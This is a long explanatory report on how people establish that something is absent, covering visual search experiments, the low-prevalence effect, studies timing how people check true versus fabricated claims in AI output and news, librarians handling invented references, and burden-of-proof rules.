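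A much larger set of data from Wolfe's laboratory fits less well. In 1998 the laboratory pooled ten years of its experiments, about a million trials in 2,500 sessions. An extra item added 14.6 milliseconds on average when the target was present and 33.0 when it was absent. The median ratio of absent to present was 2.24, but a tenth of the sessions had ratios of about 1 or less, and another tenth had ratios of 5.6 or more.

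The ratio also depended on the kind of target. Excluding sessions in which extra items added almost no time, it averaged 1.7 when a single feature such as colour set the target apart. It averaged 2.9 when the target had a unique combination of features, such as colour and orientation, and 2.8 when only the arrangement of its lines set it apart, as with a T among Ls. People gave up most readily on the single-feature searches, even compared with other searches in which they found targets at the same speed. They also made the fewest errors on those searches, so carelessness doesn't explain why they gave up sooner.

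The ratio can exceed 2 partly because people forget what they have already checked. Wolfe (2021) points out that a searcher with no memory who picks at random among n items needs n picks on average to find the target. Seeing every item at least once takes more than 2n picks on average, because the last few unseen items take many picks to hit. For ten items, the averages are 10 and about 29. In Wolfe's simulation of a searcher who remembers only the last five items, the ratio is about 3. Real ratios usually lie between 2 and 3, perhaps because people scan in a systematic order, such as top to bottom, though Wolfe says this still needs testing.

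Todd Horowitz and Wolfe tested whether people remember which places they have checked by moving every item to a new random place every 110 milliseconds. Such memory is useless in a moving display, so people with perfect memory should have needed twice as long per item as in a still display, but they needed the same time. Critics replied that participants could have watched one spot and waited for the target to appear there. A later replication supports the idea that people search moving displays differently, since their search times in those displays were about the same whether the target was present or absent. Other experiments have found only a little memory for checked items.

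Even a ratio of exactly 2 would not prove that people check everything before answering "absent", because models in which people process several items at once can produce the same ratio. People also typically miss a plainly visible T among Ls on 5–10% of the trials that contain one, even though the display stays up until they answer.

### When people give up

In 1996 Marvin Chun and Wolfe proposed an account of how people end a search without checking everything:

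1. A quick look at the whole display gives each item an activation, which is higher the more the item resembles the target.
2. The searcher inspects items one by one, starting with the highest activation.
3. The searcher ignores items below a certain threshold, and answers "absent" once none above it remain.
4. Errors and successes move the threshold. As Mazor, in *Efficient search termination without task experience*, describes it, the threshold falls after a wrong "absent" answer, so that the searcher inspects more items next time, and rises after a correct one.

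Wolfe's 2021 model replaces the activation threshold with something like a noisy timer. A quitting signal builds up during the search, and the searcher answers "absent" if the signal reaches a quitting threshold before they find a target. The threshold is proportional to the number of items on the screen. Each correct "absent" answer lowers it by one step, and each missed target raises it by a much larger step.

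The size of the larger step determines how often the searcher misses targets. To aim for an 8% miss rate when half the trials contain a target, Wolfe makes the larger step 1/0.08, or 12.5, times the smaller one. Out of 200 trials, the 100 without a target lower the threshold by 100 small steps in total (ignoring false alarms). If the searcher misses 8 of the 100 targets in the other trials, the threshold rises by 8 × 12.5 = 100 small steps, which cancels the decrease. If the searcher misses more targets, the threshold rises overall and searches get longer.

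When targets are rare, the same steps balance at a much higher miss rate. If 10% of trials have a target, 900 of every 1,000 trials have none, and those trials lower the threshold by 900 steps. The searcher would have to miss 72 of the 100 targets to raise it by the same amount. People miss fewer than that, so Wolfe's model makes the upward step larger when targets are rare, and the steps then balance at about 14 misses per 100 targets.

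In a 2013 model by Rani Moran and colleagues, the searcher may quit at any point, with a probability of

quitting signal / (quitting signal + evidence that a target could be present).

The quitting signal grows as the search goes on, so the probability of quitting starts low and approaches 1. The model may explain why people often take longer to find a target than they take, on average, to answer "absent". If they gave up at that average time, they would miss far more targets than they do. Wolfe suggests that a target they haven't yet found still adds to the evidence and keeps them looking.

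Feedback on misses can't be the whole explanation, because people seldom get it outside the laboratory. Someone who gives up looking for their keys may never learn whether the keys were there. *Mixing it up* (Wolfe, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that people adjust how long they search before quitting based on how long they take to find targets, even without feedback on their "absent" answers.

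Five experiments by Wolfe and colleagues challenge the idea that people learn when to give up a search only from recent trials. Participants did four search tasks, either in separate blocks or in a random mixture. If they had carried one threshold for giving up from trial to trial, the mixture would have made them search too long on easy tasks and probably miss more targets on hard ones. But their times and errors were much the same as in the blocks. (In the first two experiments everyone did the blocks first, so practice might have hidden any harm from mixing, but the later experiments found none either.) Wolfe and colleagues conclude that people start a search with a reasonable idea of how long it should take, drawn from a lifetime of searching, and that experience in the task only refines it.

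### Rare targets

Most things that people search for professionally are rare. A radiologist who screens for breast cancer sees about 3 to 5 cases in every 1,000. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear on 10% of trials or fewer.

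Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted cancer cases into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, and also showed the same cases to readers in a session where cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the other session. Because the cases were the same, the gap can't be explained by the clinic's cancers being harder to see, though a clinic also differs from a test session in other ways. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained airport screeners.

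Some targets are far rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

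People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but their "absent" answers are wrong less often because there are few targets to miss. When targets appear on half the trials and people miss 7% of them, about 6.5% of their "absent" answers are wrong. When targets appear on 1% of trials and people miss 30% of them, only 0.3% of those answers are wrong. A searcher who wants to be right as often as possible therefore has little reason to look longer for rare targets. But when the target is a tumour, missing it does far more harm than spending a few extra seconds looking.

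People quit searching sooner when targets are rare, but Wolfe attributes most of the extra misses to their greater reluctance to call an ambiguous item a target. Searching for longer would not correct that. Some misses seem to be hasty keypresses, because people in one experiment caught many of their own mistakes when they could take back their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials.

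Remedies have had limited success. Wolfe and his collaborators tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. People found more rare targets only when the researchers added bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested a similar method, spreading probe trials with known targets and feedback through the task. People then missed fewer rare targets, but when they were looking for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the probes. This suggests that planting false quotations in a document might not help a checker much with finding invented events.

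### Knowing what one would have noticed

Someone who sees a carton of milk on a shelf knows that the shop sells milk. A shopper who looks along the shelves and sees no durians, a fruit with a very strong smell, can conclude that the shop has none only if they also believe they would have noticed one. Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that all judgements of absence depend on such beliefs about one's own abilities. In his example, the shopper sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. The mandarin provides no information about the shop's stock, but it makes the shopper surer that there are no durians, because they have revised d in the failed-search formula.

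The idea fits experiments in which people say whether a very faint image appeared. They tend to answer "absent" more slowly and less confidently than "present", even when they are right, as though they can't tell a correct "absent" from a miss. The difference in confidence shrinks or reverses when the experimenters distract people instead of making the image faint. Mazor thinks this is because people can tell when their attention has lapsed and allow for it, but can't tell how much an image's faintness has degraded what they see.

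Mazor and Stephen Fleming also tested whether people need practice to judge when to stop. Participants looked for a red dot among blue dots, which is easy, or among blue dots and red squares, which is harder. None of the first four trials contained a target, so nobody could learn from finding one. On the first trial, people who had the easy search already answered "absent" quickly, however many dots there were. People who had the hard search took longer, and their times increased with the number of items.

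People can be wrong about whether they would have noticed something. An upside-down or mirrored letter stands out among normal ones, so people find it quickly however many letters there are. When there is no such letter, they could stop just as quickly, but they take longer with every letter added, as if they didn't know that it would have caught their eye.

People are more confident about whether their own name was on a list they studied than about whether other items were. When their name was absent, they are more confident because they assume they would have remembered it. Fritz Strack and colleagues showed that such assumptions affect people's answers. They led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember, and another group to believe that rare words are. Each group was then more likely to say that words of the kind it believed to be memorable had not been on the list.

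People can decide very quickly that they don't know something. In 1981 Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed that people first search their memory for anything relevant to a question. If they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. If they find something, they have to work out whether it answers the question, which takes longer even if the result is still "don't know". In their experiments, people were slower to say "don't know" about facts they had explicitly learned were unknown than about facts nobody had mentioned. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to memory for stories in six further experiments.

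So people don't always take longer when they have nothing to find. But "I don't know" is a much weaker answer than "no". A person asked whether they have ever shaken hands with a particular president can reasonably say no, because they would be unlikely to forget it. Someone asked whether a senator once made a certain remark may notice just as quickly that they remember nothing about it, but they can't conclude that the senator never said it without applying the closed-world assumption to their own memory.

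### From displays to documents

Most laboratory visual searches last a few seconds at most. Wolfe says it is an open question whether the rules for a 700-millisecond search for a T also apply to a ten-minute search for cancer in a set of mammograms, or to hours spent looking for a sailor lost overboard. People plan very little in short searches, but radiologists develop strategies for long ones.

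In document searches, finding that something is absent is unlikely to take the same two to three times as long as finding that it is present. Someone searching documents can tick off each one after reading it, which removes the repeated checking that pushes the ratio above 2. But they can't dismiss most of 10,000 documents at a glance, as people can with most of a visual display. A search engine or an index may rule out some documents for them, but then the answer depends on how well the index covers the collection. A reader with a deadline may also stop after the same number of hours whether or not the sentence is there, so the extra difficulty of establishing absence leads to missed items instead of extra time.

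The need to decide when to stop does carry over to document search, and so does the lack of feedback on a wrong "absent" answer. *Studying visual search without an eye tracker* offers a slightly closer parallel. In that study, people acting as inspectors compared their own list of seals and containers with a facility's list. When both lists were in the same order, an inspector had to check only one place to see whether an item was missing. When the order was random and there was no colour coding, the inspector had to look through up to 36 entries.

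*How did I miss that?* describes people who looked for several specific objects and several broad categories of object at once. They tended to stop at a time that suited the specific objects, which were quicker to find, and missed many of the objects in the broad categories. Someone who checks a document for both an exact quotation and any paraphrase of it might likewise search long enough to find the exact wording but stop too soon to find a paraphrase.

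The other risk is that a searcher who has found one thing may miss a second. Radiologists have long known of this effect and call it satisfaction of search. They first assumed that people stopped looking too early, but studies in the 1990s pointed to other causes. *Satisfaction of search*, from August 2026, did find that people gave up sooner on a less obvious target after finding an obvious one, in a task where they inspected realistic scenes for about 19 seconds on average. An editor who finds one invented quotation in an article could make the same mistake, even though finding one is a reason to suspect more.

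## Whether checkers spend longer on fabricated claims than on true ones

People looking for a letter on a screen usually take two to three times as long per item to decide that it isn't there as to find it. People who check news stories or AI answers might likewise confirm true claims quickly and take longer to reject fabricated ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. False rumours on social media take far longer to settle than true ones, but part of that time is spent waiting for events to unfold. Experiments that timed people checking AI output mostly used errors that people could catch without searching for something and failing to find it. Librarians do have to look for things that don't exist, but their accounts don't include timings.

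### How long false rumours stay open

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, followed 330 Twitter threads, each made up of a tweet about a rumour and the replies to it. The threads came from nine news events. Five were breaking news, such as the Sydney siege, and four were particular rumours, such as one that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola. Journalists on the research team decided whether each rumour had turned out true or false and, where they could, marked the tweet that settled it. The median true rumour took about 2 hours to settle, and the median false one took more than 14 hours.

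Of the 330 threads, 159 were about true rumours, 68 about false ones, and 103 about rumours that remained unverified. The journalists found a settling tweet for only 129 of the 227 true and false threads, so both medians are based on those 129, and the paper doesn't report how many of them were false. Those 129 threads came from just 41 stories, and threads about the same story share a settling tweet, so the effective sample is smaller than 129.

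Zubiaga and colleagues explain the gap by saying that it is far harder to show that a statement is false than that it is true, because counter-evidence is harder to provide. They add that their result fits common sense and earlier conjectures.

But the study measured how long decisive evidence took to appear on Twitter, and nobody recorded how long anyone spent checking. More work would not have settled some of the false rumours any sooner. In November 2014 a rumour spread that Prince would play a secret show in Toronto that night, and some people queued at the venue. Nobody outside his circle could be sure that he wouldn't play until the night was over. In March 2015 Vladimir Putin did not appear in public for ten days, and he ended the rumours that he was ill or dead by speaking on the eleventh. Checkers may have done almost no work in either case. Essien could refute the Ebola rumour just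 by denying it, so that delay depended on when he heard about it and chose to reply.

The delay also depends on what people bother to post. Authorities usually announce events that have happened, but they may not deny a false rumour until it has grown large enough to trouble them. Ordinary users don't make up for this, since they retweeted denials less than any other kind of tweet, whether the rumour was true or false.

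The 98 true or false threads without a settling tweet could bias the comparison in either direction. The real gap is wider than 2 hours against 14 if the false rumours among them took especially long to settle, and narrower if many were false rumours that someone debunked outside Twitter within an hour.

The figures are still good evidence that false rumours circulate for longer without an answer, which matters to an editor deciding what to publish in the meantime. But a fact-checking desk can't use them to estimate how many hours a false claim will take to check.

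### Checking against supplied material

To measure working time, researchers have to watch people check claims. A checker can stop after finding a fact that contradicts a false claim, so researchers should see checkers spend longer on false claims than on true ones only when nothing in the material contradicts the false claims.

Most of the timed experiments used errors that the supplied material contradicts. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Each student judged ten answers, from a pool in which half were wrong, and had up to two minutes for each. The questions contained the facts needed to answer them, so a student could find an error by comparing the answer with the question. Some students saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the answer to the same facts in the question.

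Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the detail, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of why the detail was right, though for wrong details the AI sometimes wrote that the detail was wrong.

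Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used claims that crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. Eighty participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. One group read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Another read an explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

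| Study | What the checkers had | Mean time per item | Correct verdicts when the AI was right | Correct verdicts when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Question and answer | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same, with highlights | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |
| Irons and colleagues | Whole article | 46 seconds | about 91% | about 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 84% | about 81% |
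| Irons and colleagues | AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 98% | about 40% |
| Si and colleagues | Ten passages | 152 seconds | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | AI explanation | 61 seconds | 87% | 35% |

The approximate percentages follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the details were wrong. If y is the share of wrong details that people accepted, the acceptance rate minus the accuracy equals 0.6y − 0.3. In the group with AI explanations, people accepted 86.5% of details and judged 80.8% correctly. The difference of 5.7 percentage points means y is about 60%, so they caught only about 40% of the errors.

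In the rows for Si and colleagues, the last two columns group claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation was right, not by whether the claim was true. People who read only passages never saw the explanation, so their lower score in the last column suggests that ChatGPT tended to fail on claims that were hard anyway. On those claims, people with no help scored 49%, about what guessing would give, and people shown the wrong explanation scored 35%.

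None of the three studies gives separate times for true and false items in its main results. Si and colleagues come closest, remarking that people spent about as long on a claim when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong as when it was right. Most people accepted the wrong explanations, so they spent most of that time being persuaded, and the similar times don't show that errors are as quick to detect as truths are to confirm. The most common reasons people gave for accepting them were that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and that they knew nothing about the topic.

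To find out whether fabricated claims take longer to check, we need to compare the time people take to confirm true claims with the time they take to reject false ones, leaving out wrong verdicts. Separate averages for true and false claims are not enough if they include wrong verdicts, because someone who accepts a false claim after ten seconds lowers the average for false claims without having checked anything. Irons and colleagues excluded wrong verdicts but averaged confirmations and rejections together.

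By the same calculation as before, about 85% of the correct verdicts in the explanation group confirmed accurate details, compared with about 74% in the group that had the whole article. If people take longer to reject a detail than to confirm one, part of the 20 seconds that the explanations seemed to save came from people rejecting less often.

### Errors that nothing contradicts

Some of the wrong details in the study by Irons and colleagues came closer to a real test. One article was about capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland. The AI system gave the location as Alberta, Canada, and a single mention of Scotland was enough to expose the error. Another wrong detail listed the threats to the birds as logging, road traffic and feral pigs. Reading that pine martens eat the chicks doesn't rule out pigs, so a checker may have to read the whole article to be sure it never mentions pigs.

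The researchers separated short facts, such as locations, from lists and summaries, such as threats, and found that people were less accurate and less confident about the lists and summaries. They reported accuracy and acceptance for the two types, but not how long people spent on each.

People who saw only three paragraphs couldn't tell whether a detail missing from them appeared elsewhere in the article. This group accepted 65% of the details, although 70% were right. By the calculation above, they rejected about 16% of the right ones, compared with about 9% in the group with the whole article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject a detail when the excerpts didn't settle it. They may have applied the closed-world assumption to the three paragraphs, which would have led them to reject some true details but helped them catch more errors than any other group.

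One participant in the study by Si and colleagues judged a false claim true after failing to find evidence for it. The claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, and the participant reported, "I didn't find anything about 11 tours, just a couple of them". ChatGPT also failed to find eleven tours but drew the opposite conclusion. Its explanation, which was on the participant's screen, named nine tours and concluded that the evidence didn't support eleven. Neither the participant nor ChatGPT had a complete list of the band's tours, which they would have needed to refute the number.

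The ten passages contained all the evidence needed to judge 81.5% of the claims. Every group that had any help was less accurate on the remaining claims, sometimes by a wide margin. Participants also seem not to have read everything. They spent 2.53 minutes per claim, and reading ten 188-word passages in that time would mean reading more than 700 words a minute. The interface highlighted keywords, so they probably skimmed for those. Skimming can quickly find a contradiction, but it is a poor way to establish that something is missing.

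In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge AI answers to maths problems, half of them wrong, and logged the seconds spent on every item. Those times might settle part of the question, but the main results concern accuracy, which was 83.6% when students saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. Even a full breakdown of the times would not measure a failed search, because a student exposes a wrong answer by working out the problem.

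None of the studies described here directly tests whether checkers spend longer on fabricated claims than on true ones. A direct test would give people a fixed set of documents and ask them to check both true claims that a single passage supports and invented claims that no passage supports or contradicts. It would have no time limit, because a limit would cut off the long searches the test needs to measure, and it would time correct confirmations and correct rejections separately.

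### Verdicts in two seconds

People sometimes judge a claim without searching first, and they then decide quickly on true and false claims alike. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 40 volunteers compared short AI-written descriptions with pictures. Some descriptions contained exactly one wrong word, and the volunteers had 15 seconds to find it or judge the description correct. Five people judged each description, for 4,470 judgements in all.

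Everyone noticed that one description of a picture wrongly called the sky cloudless. People can reject a fabrication like this as quickly as they can confirm a truth, because they can see at first sight that it is wrong. Another description of the same picture wrongly said that a boat was made of wood. Only one person in five caught that error. The median response took 2.3 seconds, although the volunteers knew that some descriptions contained errors and had more than 12 seconds left. Most people evidently accepted the claim without looking closely at the boat, because boats are often wooden.

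Generalising from the 2.3 seconds would be a mistake. Pang and colleagues called an error obvious if at least four of the five people found it, and elusive if no more than two did. If exactly three found it, they called it elusive only when the median response took longer than 12 seconds. Their 219 elusive errors therefore include some that people passed over in moments and others that took them nearly the whole time. Because they sorted the errors partly by response time, the categories aren't independent evidence of how long each kind takes.

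The example shows why a short average time for false claims is hard to interpret. It could mean that most of the fabrications were absurd enough for checkers to reject quickly, or that they were so plausible that nobody checked them. The experiment with highlighted answers points to the second explanation, because students with highlights decided 15 seconds sooner on average and missed 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights.

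Si and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how long people took and how accurate their verdicts were across all groups (r = 0.099). Among those who read ChatGPT's explanations, people who took longer were less accurate, but this may be chance because the group had only 16 people.

### Looking for references that don't exist

Chatbots sometimes invent sources, and people now ask librarians to find them. The experiments leave out this kind of search. An invented reference is a false claim that a source exists, and often no catalogue contains anything that contradicts it.

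In Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Sarah Falls, who heads researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, says that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". Her library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of its emailed reference questions. Some cite invented publications, and others cite invented letters or documents that would exist in only one copy.

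It is harder to show that a unique document doesn't exist than to show that a published article doesn't. A librarian can look up an article at the page that the citation gives. If the journal is invented, like the Journal of International Relief, which the International Committee of the Red Cross warned about, its absence from periodical catalogues is strong evidence of that. A single letter from 1862 might be in another archive or in a box that nobody has catalogued in detail, so a catalogue search is much less likely to find it even if it exists.

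In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, head of reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, says she can't definitively prove that an article doesn't exist. But she can say where she would expect to find it if it were real, and that it isn't there. This is an informal estimate of d, the detection probability.

Marcyk also says that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a citation somebody sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get hold of. The formula for failed searches shows why failing to find an item is now a stronger reason to suspect the request. Suppose a librarian's search finds 90% of the real items requested. If 99% of requests are for real items, an item the search misses still has a 91% chance of existing, and the librarian should try the next database. If only half of requests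 are for real items, the chance is 9%, and it makes sense to stop. The 99% and the half are illustrations, not estimates for any library.

Invented references might not take longer to check than real ones everywhere. A librarian who has learned to suspect them can stop searching sooner, but will sometimes tell a reader that a real document doesn't exist. Falls expects her library to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose which ones came from AI. It will probably also tell users that it must limit the time it spends verifying references. If that limit is fixed, an invented reference takes all the allowed time, but so does a real one that is hard to find.

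All of this evidence is testimony, though Falls and Marcyk have seen far more of these requests than any researcher has, and their accounts agree with each other and with the theory. Neither says how many minutes a real reference takes to check and how many an invented one takes. The 15% is an estimate, and it refers to questions that ChatGPT generated, not to questions that cite something invented. Memory could also exaggerate the difference, since an hour-long search that finds nothing is probably easier to recall than one of the many that succeeded in two minutes. A library could measure the difference by recording the time spent on each request and whether the item turned up.

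### When a search finds support for something false

In the cases discussed so far, someone checking a fabricated claim either searched and found nothing or didn't search. A search of the open web may also return other pages that repeat the claim. The checker then spends time searching and ends up more convinced that the claim is true.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this in five experiments with people in the United States. Participants judged whether popular articles from the past day or two were true, and the researchers encouraged or required some of them to search online first. Professional fact-checkers (six in the first experiment) rated the articles at the same time as the participants, and their most common rating counted as correct. The table gives the change, in percentage points,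 in the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | People who judged false articles | Change for false articles | Change for true articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | 1,748 | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 1,010 | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Same people, same articles as in 2, three to six months later | 982 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
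| 4 | Same people, articles on COVID-19, within 72 hours | 386 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, within 72 hours, with searches recorded | 1,072 | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. In the first four, it increased the number of people who believed a false article by about a fifth. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false.

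In experiments 2 to 4, the same people answered twice, so some of the change could come from reconsidering rather than from the search. That can't explain the results of experiments 1 and 5, in which the researchers randomly assigned people to search or not.

In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones. People in these experiments seem to have become more willing to believe whatever they looked up, rather than worse at telling true from false. In experiments 2 and 4, belief in false articles rose more, and the gains for true ones were too small to rule out chance. True articles from little-known outlets usually gained much more than those from mainstream outlets, as we would expect if people search mainly to see whether anyone else is reporting the story.

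Experiment 5 suggests that the false support came from unreliable sites in the search results. Aslett and colleagues recorded participants' Google results with a browser extension and classified the sites using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability. Of the people who searched for a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched for a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people when at least a tenth of their links were unreliable, but not among people who saw only very reliable sites. This doesn't prove that the links caused the belief, since the researchers didn't assign results at random, and people who typed poor queries may also have been easier to convince.

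The results depended heavily on how people worded their queries. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable link, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because searching for a headline leads back to the article itself, but with the original article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it brought up mainly the sites that used it.

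A checker who searches for the exact words of a suspicious claim is using the same method as someone looking for a quotation in 10,000 documents. The method works when the documents are independent of the claim. On the web, whoever invented the claim may have supplied some of the documents, or other sites may have copied those documents.

The formula for failed searches assumed that a search never raises a false alarm. Let f be the chance that a search returns apparent support for a false claim. If the search does return support, the chance that the claim is true is

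pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and no false alarms, 100% of the claims for which the checker finds support are true. If f is 0.3, this drops to 75%. Of 1,000 claims, 500 are true, and the checker finds support for 450 of them, but also for 150 of the 500 false ones. To raise the percentage again, the checker has to find out where each supporting page got its information. One supporting page is then no longer enough to end the search, so checking a true claim takes longer as well.

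False claims often have apparent support outside search engines too. In the Twitter rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, people posted links, pictures, quotations or arguments about false rumours about as often as about true ones before anyone had confirmed or debunked them. In the median false rumour, 89% of the tweets that took a position or asked for more information included such evidence, compared with 85% in the median true one. News organisations tended to support rumours whether they later proved true or false.

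Other researchers have found that searching helps. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed 560 people nine AI-written answers each, of which three were correct, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. Some participants also saw Google results, and others ran their own search. Both groups rated the wrong answers as less accurate than people without results did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for badly wrong answers was about 2.65, compared with 3.01 without results, and for slightly wrong ones it was about 3.4, compared with 3.66. Those who searched for themselves also rated the correct answers higher. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

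The most likely reason for the difference is the evidence available to people who searched. The questions in the study by Nahar and colleagues had established answers, and about 91% of the search results contained a correct one. A participant who looked up a wrong answer would usually find a fact that contradicted it, much as someone checking a false founding date would find the true one in a company register. Someone who looks up a story invented yesterday may find no such fact, because no reliable outlet has written about it.

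The delay before fact-checks appear can't fully explain the difference, though. In the third experiment by Aslett and colleagues, people searched for the false articles three to six months after publication, and their belief in them still rose almost as much as when people searched in the first two days.

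## Rules and complete records that make absence cheaper to check

A rule about evidence or a complete record can spare a checker most of the work of looking for something that isn't there. If whoever makes a claim must supply the evidence for it, the checker can reject an unsupported claim without searching everywhere. If a record is known to be complete, a missing entry is enough to establish absence. But under the rule, the checker also rejects true claims whose evidence is lost or private, and relying on the record means trusting whoever vouches for it.

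### Making the claimant supply the witness

In philosophy and law, the burden of proof is the duty to give enough evidence for a position. Under an old Latin maxim, it falls on the person who asserts something, not the person who denies it. This makes sense for existence claims because someone who says that a sentence appears in one of 10,000 documents has presumably seen it there and can say which. If they don't, the checker can treat the claim as unproved without reading any of the documents.

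Treating the claim as false just because nobody has proved it would be a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. But a claimant's failure to produce evidence does count against the claim, and the formula for failed searches gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that people whose claims are true produce good evidence 80% of the time when asked, and people whose claims are false never do. Asking then works like a search with a detection probability d of 0.8. If the claimant produces no evidence, the probability of a claim that began at even odds falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If the evidence would be private or long lost even for a true claim, d is close to zero and the failure to produce it is almost no evidence against the claim.

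Courts divide the burden of proof in two. A party must first produce enough evidence for the court to consider the matter, then persuade the court to the applicable standard, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" in US criminal trials. Once a party has met its burden, the other side has to answer.

The maxim works badly when someone asserts an absence. Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, because no evidence could rule out the devil's existence. Legal systems avoid this problem by moving the burden to the other side or by giving the party that bears it a right to information. Suppose a company patents a way of making a product, and a rival starts selling the same product. The patent holder can't see into the rival's factory. A court can presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival shows that it used another, or it can order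 the rival to hand over its records. Either way, the work falls on the party that can do it easily. US patent law allows the presumption only if the patent holder first shows that infringement is likely and that it made a reasonable effort to find out which process the rival used.

Fact-checkers publish similar rules. In *Principles of PolitiFact*, Adair (2013) wrote that the site's staff try to verify a statement themselves, but that "the burden of proof is on the person making the statement". They also judge a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, the editors who decide a rating ask whether the speaker provided evidence.

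A 2012 case shows what the rule can and can't do. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, said an investor had told him that Mitt Romney, then running for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. Romney denied it, but he had released only one full tax return, for 2010, when he paid about $3 million. Jacobson (2012), in *Harry Reid says anonymous source told him Mitt Romney didn’t pay taxes*, found that Reid's only evidence was his unnamed source. Jacobson also cited indirect evidence against the claim. Only about 0.5% of Americans who reported more than $200,000 of income in 2009 owed no US income tax, and tax experts thought ten such years extremely unlikely for someone with Romney's kind of income. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", which it reserves for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous.

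Nieman Lab observed that nobody could know whether Romney had paid taxes until someone produced evidence. Language Log objected that PolitiFact couldn't know whether Reid was lying about what he had heard. Both points seem right. The burden rule by itself supports a verdict of "unproved", and the tax statistics support "very unlikely", but "Pants on Fire" goes further than either. Reid eventually dropped the claim, saying in 2015, "Of course he paid taxes" (The Washington Times, 2015).

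Reid's claim that Romney had paid no taxes for ten years was also a claim of absence. A single return showing a payment in those years would have refuted it, and Romney had the returns. Reid argued on the Senate floor that Romney should therefore prove he had paid. That resembles the reasoning in the patent case, but Reid skipped the step in which the accuser first shows that the accusation is likely. Without that step, anyone could force anyone else to publish private papers by making up an accusation.

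*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often a strict burden rule would reject claims that have evidence somewhere. Two annotators searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for evidence on 1,448 medical claims from Twitter. They read the titles and abstracts of the first five results for a ready-made query, then spent up to three minutes refining the query. They found at least partial support for 903 claims, evidence against 98, and nothing they could use for 447.

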